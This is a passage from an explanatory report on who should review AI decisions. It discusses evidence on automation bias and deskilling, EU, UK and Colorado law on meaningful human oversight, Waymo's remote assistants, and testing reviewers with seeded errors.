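A preprint by Puppart and Aru comes closer to testing training. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, they found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. Perhaps such courses are too general, since telling people that AI makes mistakes does not help them recognise one. Showing reviewers the errors their own system tends to make, then testing them on new examples, might work better. But this may not be enough if reviewers see only a few examples or mostly correct ones. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study had seen sample predictions from the same AI before they started, and its worst errors still misled them.

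### Skills that fade with AI use

A reviewer's expertise can also decline after hiring. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI between September 2021 and March 2022, some before and some after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28% to 22%.

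eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that researchers called this automation bias. Deskilling is a better word for it, because in these procedures the doctors had no AI output to accept. They seem to have become worse at searching by themselves, or less motivated to do it. Some experts think that fatigue contributed, since the total number of procedures had increased. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so they could not rule this out.

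The study also did not measure how well the doctors caught an AI's mistakes. But a doctor who can no longer find a growth without help seems unlikely to notice that the AI has missed one. The decline came within months, far too soon for most systems of licensing or recertification to detect. A hospital could protect against it by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking their results. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first, which did not improve accuracy in their experiment, may still help doctors keep their skills, though it takes some extra time.

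### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better, so even an excellent doctor can make the results worse if the AI is better still.

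People with AI help usually did better than people without it, so the meta-analysis gives no reason to take AI away from doctors. But it suggests that adding a human to a very accurate system can reduce accuracy. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so the conditions in which people reduced accuracy are probably more common now.

Newer experiments have produced consistent results. In the heart-sound study, the AI was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, but the participants using it were correct only 81% of the time. They overruled it too often when it was working and not often enough when it was failing.

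In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, from 2026, five board-certified cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Without the AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. That rate fell only slightly when they could see the AI's results, even though the AI gave every severe case a high probability. Most of their errors were in a type of severe stenosis with less striking measurements, and they often kept their original diagnosis after the AI indicated the correct one. The AI did make their reading faster and more consistent. It also flagged some moderate cases, so accepting all its results would have led to some over-diagnosis.

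The confidence that protects experts from an AI's mistakes may also have kept these cardiologists from correcting their own. When discussing their senior residents' success, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an opinion they have already formed.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. So a reviewer can pay less attention because the AI seems sure, and then overrule it anyway. Agarwal and colleagues also consider policies that automate some decisions and send others to people with AI help. If the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, such a policy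 would save people's attention for cases where they can still contribute.

A doctor who is right only 80% of the time could still be a useful reviewer of an AI that is right 95% of the time, provided they can recognise the 5% of cases the AI gets wrong. Recognising those cases is a different skill from making the diagnosis, and most of these experiments did not ask anyone to practise it.

### Which kinds of expertise the experiments support

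| Experiment | How the reviewers differed | Kind of expertise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Experience in radiology | Long domain experience, but only as partial protection |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Stage of training and a breast rotation | Domain training, when the findings are already in words |
| The aneurysm experiment | Experience reading scans | Long domain experience, against false alarms |
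| Columbia DBMI | Laypeople and physicians | General medical training, against persuasive explanations |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Students, residents and experienced doctors | None clearly; experience made no difference |
| Yu and colleagues | Years, specialty, use of AI tools and accuracy | Tested domain skill, not years of service |
| Horowitz and Kahn | General background in AI | Extensive AI knowledge, very tentatively |
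| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers' age, education, subject and technological confidence | None clearly; technological confidence may even hurt |
| The trial of AI-trained physicians | All had AI training | None; it had no untrained group |

Research best supports domain expertise, especially when the reviewer can check the AI's answer against clear evidence. There is hardly any support for system expertise, meaning knowledge of a particular AI's weaknesses, mainly because researchers have not tested it properly. Nobody seems to have given the same faulty AI to domain experts, system experts and people with both kinds of expertise, and then compared how many errors each group caught. Researchers also don't seem to have randomly assigned experienced doctors to training on one system's known failures and checked whether the doctors still caught those failures months later.

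The value of a credential is also untested. In the NHS, radiographers and radiologists read mammograms about equally well, so researchers could test it by showing both groups the same wrong AI suggestions. If the radiographers rejected them as often as the radiologists did, it would be hard to argue that only a doctor should check the AI. A similar experiment is needed to test whether a reviewer's rank matters. In all of the experiments in this section, participants could reject the AI's answer without annoying a supervisor or missing a target.

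The hardest comparison to arrange is one in which AI errors are as rare as they are in practice. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, each radiologist saw 12 wrong suggestions in only 40 mammograms. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, each would have to read about 1,200 to see as many. Researchers could run such a comparison more cheaply by adding a few known errors to reviewers' ordinary work over several months, with a safeguard to correct any missed errors before they affected a patient.

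## What the law means by a competent reviewer

Laws in Europe and the United States already describe the people who must check automated decisions, usually with words such as "competence" and "authority" instead of a degree, licence or rank. Employers have to decide who fits the description, and may find out only in court that they chose badly.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that supply the systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

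- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or disregard the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the necessary support.

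All five items on Article 14's list concern the system or the power to overrule it, so someone could do them without knowing much about medicine or hiring. The only basis for requiring domain expertise is the word "competence" in Article 26(2), which the Act doesn't define. One hospital could read it as requiring a radiologist, and another as requiring a trained radiographer. The Act is probably right to allow both, since the two professions perform similarly in British breast screening.

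The wording is weaker than it looks, though. A provider can enable people to override a system by giving them a working button and a good manual, even if their employer allows them only 15 seconds per case. People can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. Puppart and Aru's short course in AI literacy presumably made people more aware, but it did not reduce their over-reliance.

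Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false matches get past both. But both are looking at the same pair of photographs, so the second reviewer adds less protection than that figure suggests. If the same blurred image fools them both, as many as 20% could get through. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, even though a false match there can do someone great harm.

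Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but that year's amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The amendments did not change Article 14's wording.

Employers may get more detail from technical standards. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) mention European and international standards then in development that would guide compliance checks. They warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

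### Meaningful involvement in data-protection law

The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The restriction does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so companies have a strong reason to say that someone was involved.

In the Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for evidence of what the employees had contributed. Their knowledge and power counted only to the extent that Uber could show the employees had used them. An interview, like the one Uber held with the fourth driver, can give staff information that the software doesn't have.

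On the same day, the court ruled that Ola, another ride-hailing company, had to tell drivers how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about their work. The competence of a company's staff makes no difference when a score takes effect without anyone considering it.

The EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even when a bank employee signs the rejection letter.

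Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long advised that reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation together with other factors and have the authority and competence to go against it. Neither the Act nor this advice names a qualification for reviewers.

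The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists common assumptions about oversight that are too optimistic, including that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the authority to decide. The paper recommends that operators have enough time, decent working conditions and a clear interface, as well as the necessary expertise.

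The Supervisor's paper also defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This definition is more demanding than the legal test, which the paper does not try to interpret. A conscientious expert might read every file and still make a very accurate system slightly worse, as the research by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests can happen. A court would probably accept that the expert was meaningfully involved, but the oversight would not be meaningful under the Supervisor's definition.

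### When Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Colorado specifies what an organization has to prove in more detail than the EU does. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, as signed by the governor in May 2026 and effective on 1 January 2027. The Act covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies only if software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The Colorado General Assembly's text excludes tools that only summarize or organize information for a person, without producing a score or recommendation.

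An employer that uses AI scores might therefore want to argue that the scores played a trivial part because a manager made the real decision. The rules the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November make that argument harder. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provision, Rule 6.2. Under this rule, the state presumes that an AI output influenced a decision if the output ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

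The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. It can show that they:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had the subject-matter expertise to do it

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on the AI's list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

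The mention of time is an important addition. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible versions of this test, and neither mentioned time. Cigna's medical directors had medical training and the power to approve a claim, but they could hardly have shown that 1.2 seconds was enough to review one.

One of the August versions listed another kind of evidence, that the person had recorded a judgement before the AI's output was available. An early judgement is good evidence of independence only if the final decision follows it or the reviewer had a good reason to change their mind. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people recorded correct answers and then abandoned them when the AI disagreed.

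The adopted rules also count a decision that was inconsistent with the AI's output as evidence that the output didn't influence it. That evidence is weaker than it seems when the decision is about an amount. Suppose software recommends a $2,500 security deposit, and a manager who would otherwise have charged $1,500 settles on $2,200. The manager departed from the recommendation, but it still raised the tenant's deposit by $700.

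Agreement is ambiguous too, because a careful manager with a good system will agree with it most of the time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. The request has some merit, since seeing a score is not the same as relying on it. But a rejected applicant can't find out what the manager read or for how long, while the employer can keep a record, so it makes sense for the employer to have to produce the evidence.

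An employer that rebuts the presumption takes the decision outside the Act. That rewards employers for giving managers the time to look at more than a score. The rejected applicant also loses the Act's right to a second review, even if the manager looked carefully and got it wrong.

California has a similar threshold in privacy regulations that take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the regulations apply only when a business uses software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. California specifies knowledge of the system, while Colorado's evidence list specifies knowledge of the subject. An experienced recruiter who doesn't know what a score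 of 71 means could therefore meet Colorado's expertise condition but fail California's.

### Who reviews a rejection in Colorado

If the Act applies, someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for meaningful human review. Staney reports that the organization must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist in it.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set out who could review AI decisions. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or one of that person's subordinates, presumably because a subordinate might be afraid to say that the boss was wrong. A junior employee in another department could still qualify. The draft also barred upper management from steering reviewers and required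 that reviewers be protected from retaliation.

The reviewer's knowledge of the subject had to match the seriousness of the outcome. Training had to cover the subject, objective decision-making and the information the software uses. The draft's examples show why one person may struggle to meet all these requirements. In one, software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, without accounting for an investigation that cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence, which any competent property manager could do. In another, the software makes the same recommendation for a tenant with a spotless payment record. The reviewer suspects that the software is broken and has it audited, which takes system expertise that few property managers have.

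In a third example, an applicant is refused a shop's credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as designed and that the applicant's credit score was too low, and the review can end there. That is reasonable if the shop wants that cut-off. But a reviewer who checks only for malfunctions will never discover that the software is correctly applying a bad rule.

The draft treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. It would have been better without this, because a reviewer who reversed every rejection without reading the files would seem to be doing meaningful reviews. The draft's record-keeping rule is more useful. It would require organizations to keep records of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and the written reasons. An inspector could use the timestamps to quickly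 spot reviews as rushed as Cigna's.

The right to a review is limited to what is "commercially reasonable", and the draft counted the availability of qualified reviewers as one factor in deciding that. A company that never trained any reviewers might try to use the shortage as an excuse. The draft limited this excuse by requiring the company to prove that a review would be unreasonable, and by presuming that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need.

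Businesses objected to the cost and the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, said its members might have two months or less after the requirements were settled to build their compliance programmes, including a review function staffed by qualified, trained people. Crenshaw wanted at least a year and complained that the state had not estimated the costs. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind anyone later.

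In practice, companies may have longer to comply. Staney notes that the adopted rules are not yet final and that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

### Naming a profession, describing competence or demanding proof

Legislators who want good reviewers can name a profession, describe the competence required, or require proof that the review works. Many laws combine these approaches, but each fails in a different way.

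California's SB 1120 reserves medical-necessity denials for physicians and other licensed professionals. A rule that names a profession is easy to enforce, because an inspector can look up a licence in a minute without relying on the employer's word. The inspector can do this before the reviewer has harmed anybody, and a licensing board can remove a careless reviewer from the whole industry. But a licence doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the file. Such a rule can also exclude capable people, as the American rule on mammograms excludes radiographers, and it becomes expensive when the named profession is short of staff.

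For most automated decisions, the law also has no profession to name, because nobody licenses people to judge whether a hiring score is fair or whether a driver has committed fraud. A law that covers as many uses as the AI Act more or less has to describe competence in general terms. The Digital Services Act does the same with "appropriately qualified staff". A general description can stay the same when the technology changes, and it lets an employer pick whoever does the job best, but the employer usually also decides whether its own choice was good enough. Under the proposed Part 108, the FAA would reduce this problem for drone companies by approving and inspecting them, which requires a regulator with enough staff and knowledge.

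Colorado's rebuttal evidence and the Uber ruling come closer to requiring proof. This is the best way to deal with nominal review, because the organization, which holds the records, has to show what the reviewer did. But it only has to prove that someone carried out a proper process. The cardiologists who misdiagnosed a fifth of severe heart-valve cases could still have documented their time, training, authority and evidence. Requiring proof also creates paperwork, and recruiters who have to write a justification for every candidate will soon use a language model to write most of them.

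### Testing overseers instead of ticking boxes

To prove that a review works, an organization would have to show that its reviewers catch errors. Langer and colleagues compare two ways an auditor could check compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, the auditor would confirm, for example, that the overseers had received adequate training and been told about automation bias, and that the system had a stop button. With an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while the auditor measured whether they noticed bad outputs and whether they intervened and overrode decisions when they should.

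Checklists are quick and cheap, and they catch basic failures such as a missing override. But an auditor could always add another item about the overseer's skills or the length of the shift, and an organization can satisfy every item even if its overseers never catch a mistake.

A test measures what matters, whether the overseer catches errors, but it takes a lot of work. Langer and colleagues think organizations would need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to run and interpret one. Results from one workplace may not apply in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Experts may also disagree about which outputs the overseer should have rejected. For example, fairness has several definitions, and a system cannot always satisfy them all at once.

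This kind of test is manageable for a large organization. Suppose an auditor plants 50 errors among 500 cases and a reviewer catches 40 of them. The reviewer's true catch rate is probably between about 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything. The auditor should use the other 450 cases to count how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. At three minutes a case, the test takes 25 hours per reviewer. Testing all of NaviHealth's 122 or so medical directors would take about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

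A fixed pass mark for reviewers would be a mistake, however, because a reviewer who improves one system's results can make a more accurate system's results worse. The law would have to require a comparison of results with and without the reviewer, and allow for the possibility that some reviews should stop or change.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test when the checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, because review that exists in name only often gets a clear pass on a checklist. Regulators would do better to order tests where the decisions are serious and numerous, and at some organizations chosen at random.

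A 25-hour test is unreasonable for a small organization, such as a landlord with 40 flats who may deal with one disputed score a year. Instead, the company that sells the scoring software could run the test once, with people like its customers' staff, and publish how many errors they caught. The landlord would then know whether an ordinary property manager can check the software or whether the job needs someone with more training.

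## How organizations choose their reviewers

Few organizations have to prove that their reviewers catch errors. If they did, they would probably test people before giving them the job. Instead, they usually choose on other grounds, such as who is available at the right price, who can carry the legal liability, who a profession insists on, or who will satisfy a regulator. These criteria can produce a good reviewer, but they don't test whether the person can catch errors.

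### Supply, liability and professional territory

Organizations that can't find enough qualified people often change a job's requirements before anyone knows whether those requirements matter. The Air Force stopped requiring flying experience when it ran short of drone pilots, and the NHS trained radiographers to read mammograms because it lacked radiologists. The radiographers turned out to read them about as well as radiologists, so a shortage can show that a requirement is unnecessary. But an employer under the same pressure could also drop a necessary one, as a platform does if it hires cheap contract moderators who can't follow the local dialect.

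Companies also have legal reasons to put a professional between their software and the public. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device rules. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients does not qualify. The company therefore benefits from having a doctor review the software's advice, even if the doctor rarely changes it.

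Liability affects how reviewers work as well as whom organizations choose. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had caught it. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to go along with the AI's alarms, including some they believe are false.

Professions have their own interest in who gets the work. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that they compete for "jurisdiction", his term for control over particular tasks. A profession claims a task by arguing to lawmakers, to the public and in the workplace that only its knowledge equips people to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. It may win full control, or settle for supervising or advising another occupation. New technology reopens settled disputes and creates tasks that nobody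 controls yet.

Checking an AI's output is one of these new tasks. When Utah's medical board said that the law reserves prescription refills for licensed practitioners, it was claiming jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. Abbott also noticed that people who work together pick up one another's skills, so the division of labour in a busy workplace is much less clear-cut than the legal one. A nurse who has dealt with hundreds of sepsis alerts may judge them better than a newly qualified doctor, but the hospital may still allow only the doctor to dismiss them.

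A profession can be right about a task while also protecting its income. Abbott's theory helps explain which group wins control of the work, but it doesn't show whether that group would do it best.

Finally, an organization may want a reviewer mainly to show a regulator that someone is responsible. Direct evidence of this motive is scarce, since companies are unlikely to write it down, but some arrangements are hard to explain otherwise. Cigna, for example, paid doctors to spend 1.2 seconds on a claim, which got it a doctor's signature at little cost but was a poor way to find errors.

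### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer hired for their signature may also end up with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person with little control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, protecting the system and the company behind it.

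One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access, in the terms Sterz and colleagues use.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever Uber's software was driving, and months earlier it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television show on a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and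 received three years' probation.

Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so it seems fair to blame Vasquez for watching television behind the wheel. But Uber had decided that one person should sit alone for hours watching a car that seldom needed help, and its managers could have predicted that attention would wander. Elish's idea is most useful as a check on the job before anything goes wrong. A reviewer who would take most of the blame for a failure should have enough information, time and power to prevent it.

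### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they require people to do things that research shows they mostly can't do, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies fail to protect anyone and also do harm. A promise of human oversight reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

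Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Choosing a reviewer comes late in this process, which is sensible because a better-qualified caseworker will not make a welfare agency's software worth using if it predicts the wrong thing.

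People are sometimes better at oversight than Green's argument suggests. The child-welfare workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied overrode badly miscalculated scores more often than other scores. That evidence still fits Green's proposal, because an agency could present it when seeking approval. A stronger objection is that if caseworkers make worse decisions without software, a year of public review means another year of those decisions.

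Legal scholar Johann Laux (2024) would keep human overseers but design institutions around distrust of them, for instance by having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone holds the post. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that oversight is unreliable but thinks researchers and regulators have focused too much on the pairing of one person with one machine. On this view, the quality of a review depends largely on the reviewer's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected.

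### Different purposes, different people

Law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They identify nine purposes. Six appear below, each with the quality it seems to require most.

| Purpose of the human | What the person needs most |
|---|---|
| Correct the system's mistakes | Skill at recognising them |
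| Take over when the system fails | Recent practice at doing the task without it |
| Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of the rules, and an ability to explain them |
| Treat the affected person with dignity | Time to listen |
| Be accountable | Real control over the outcome |
| Slow the process down | Authority to make others wait |

The remaining purposes of human review are to preserve jobs, to stand in for human values and to connect the system with its users. Someone who serves one purpose well may serve another badly. For example, a patient listener who spends an hour on each appeal would be a poor choice to take control of a drone in an emergency.

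Error rates alone don't determine whether an organization should keep a reviewer. Suppose a housing officer reviews a landlord's AI decisions, explains refusals to tenants and hears their side, but makes the decisions very slightly less accurate. The landlord might reasonably keep the officer for the sake of the tenants' dignity, but shouldn't describe the reviews as a way to reduce errors.

Small organizations can't hire a separate reviewer for each purpose, and the purposes overlap. By interviewing the fourth driver in the Amsterdam case, Uber both treated the driver with respect and learned facts that its software lacked. It would still help if employers named the main purpose before writing the job advertisement.

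### Waymo's remote assistants

Remote assistance for driverless cars is a new job that no profession controls. At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed under questioning from Senator Ed Markey that some of the company's remote assistants worked overseas, according to Markey's office. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that Markey called this "a safety issue". Peña answered that the assistants "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles".

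Markey had written to seven companies the day before, and later published replies from Waymo, the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), and others. Waymo wrote in its letter of 17 February that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in two Philippine cities, where contractors help supervise them.

All of Waymo's assistants need a driver's licence, but those in the Philippines hold a Philippine one. They must also have a clean driving record, pass drug tests and speak upper-intermediate English. Waymo teaches them the road rules of the places where its cars operate, certifies them separately for each kind of request, and retrains them every six months.

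Waymo's assistants don't watch its cars continuously. A car contacts one when it needs help, such as with judging whether the cabin is clean or getting round an obstacle. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car's software determines whether to use the advice. Only a senior team in the United States handles crashes and contact with police. That team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo said the team had never done this outside training.

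At Waymo, the software reviews a human assistant's suggestion, which reverses the usual arrangement. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, thinks Waymo understates the assistants' role. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls them remote drivers "in a very real sense", though without full remote control.

An incident with a school bus gives Koopman's view some support. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo's ability to reject bad advice gave little protection, because a car that requests help when it can't interpret a scene is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

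Markey's office objects that the test for a foreign licence doesn't cover American road rules. This concern is reasonable, since someone who learned to drive elsewhere might never have had to stop for a school bus. But the office does not establish where this assistant was or which licence they held, and someone with a Michigan licence could have made the same mistake because the picture was poor or they looked too quickly. Waymo would learn more by showing its assistants 100 recordings of school buses, half with the stop sign out, than by checking where they were licensed.

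Distance also matters less for this work than for steering. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the Philippines, compared with 150 for the American centres. An extra tenth of a second is small when the whole exchange takes several seconds, although an outdated picture could mislead an assistant if the traffic is changing quickly. Delay matters more for Tesla's operators, who can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

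Waymo says it uses several sites because it needs round-the-clock service and backup centres. Lower wages in the Philippines are an obvious attraction too, but the company has not published what it pays. Waymo and the other six companies also refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders can't work out how often the assistants are wrong. Waymo has 70 assistants on duty day and night and provides 400,000 trips a week, so assistants can spend at most roughly 1.8 minutes on each trip on average.

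### Who may assist a driverless car

California has since tightened some of its rules, but not the ones on where assistants work. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had proposed a permit for each remote assistant. The *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped the idea because assistants do not drive and may change jobs so often that permits would burden the industry. A draft of the testing rules from the California DMV (2026) required companies to train and certify assistants for each type of request. It also required a valid driver's licence, without specifying a state or country. The department updated its rules on 28 April, according to the California State Assembly (2026).

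State legislators considered going further. According to a California State Assembly summary, an earlier version of SB 1246 would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence. SEIU 1021, a union that campaigns with gig workers, some of whom could lose work to driverless taxis, welcomed the bill in *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*. Reason Foundation called the licence rule arbitrary in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, and objected to a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles that did not account for how often the vehicles request help.

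The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the location and licence requirements now apply to remote drivers, but no such requirement is listed for assistants. If Waymo's description of its staff is right, the company can keep using people in the Philippines. Who can have the job therefore depends on whether the law counts it as a driver's or an assistant's.

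Other proposals would cover assistants directly. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) describes a federal bill from May that would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to be in the United States. Rogers's *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (2026) describes a Washington, DC, bill, revised in November, that would let the city require driver's licences for remote operators, limit their hours and set how many vehicles each may handle. Limits on hours and workload would probably improve the advice more than a rule about location, since a tired assistant can misread a scene wherever they work.

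### Choosing by measured performance

Waymo already does part of what a performance-based system would require. Its trainees work through recordings of real events, and it scores assistants on correctness and handling time. Tesla audits random requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if they have gaps in their knowledge. But neither company gave results in its letters to Markey. Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme against an industry standard. That audit covered training and procedures, so it was closer to a checklist than to a test of how often assistants are right.

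An organization that wanted to choose reviewers by results would first define the errors it most needs them to catch. At Waymo, for example, an assistant who reports that a bus's stop sign is folded when it is out has made a dangerous mistake. The opposite mistake delays the passenger by about a minute, so the company should count the two separately.

Candidates would then take a test like one an auditor might give, with planted errors (seeded cases) and at the speed of the real job. People without the usual credential should be able to take it too, unless the law requires the credential, so that the organization can learn whether the credential helps.

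The test is much better at identifying weak candidates than at ranking good ones. If one person catches 40 of 50 seeded errors and another catches 35, chance could easily explain the gap. Reliably distinguishing someone who catches 80% of errors from someone who catches 70% would take about 290 seeded errors per person if they saw different cases. For most jobs it makes more sense to set a minimum score and use other criteria to choose among those who pass.

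Once reviewers start work, managers need to know how many AI decisions each reviewer overrides and how many of those overrides are correct. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Overrides that were right | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| System errors missed | 10 | 40 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 80 | 45 |

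Reviewers A and B both override 5% of decisions, but A removes most of the errors while B introduces more than he or she corrects. C's overrides are always correct, yet C misses 90% of the errors, so a manager who looked only at override accuracy would promote the wrong person. A low override rate might mean that the reviewer isn't paying attention or that the system is excellent, and a high one might mean that the system is bad or that the reviewer is careful or stubborn.

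Seeded cases can also reveal what reviewers miss in their ordinary work, if they come without warning and are rare enough that nobody becomes more alert than usual.

The organization can use the same tests to set the workload. It could gradually increase the pace until reviewers start to miss more errors, then hire enough people to keep the pace below that level. It should repeat the test late in a shift. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work, and neither company has published evidence that its assistants stay accurate until the end of a shift. Scoring people on handling time, as Waymo does, can also push them to answer quickly on the cases that need the most thought.

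Airport security has tested screeners with seeded cases for decades. X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and record whether the screener notices, a method called threat image projection. The US government keeps most of the results secret. In 2015 ABC News reported leaked results from a different kind of test, in which undercover investigators got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The NHS is more open. Researchers have published studies of its twice-yearly test for mammogram readers, but it measures how well people read scans, not how well they correct an AI.

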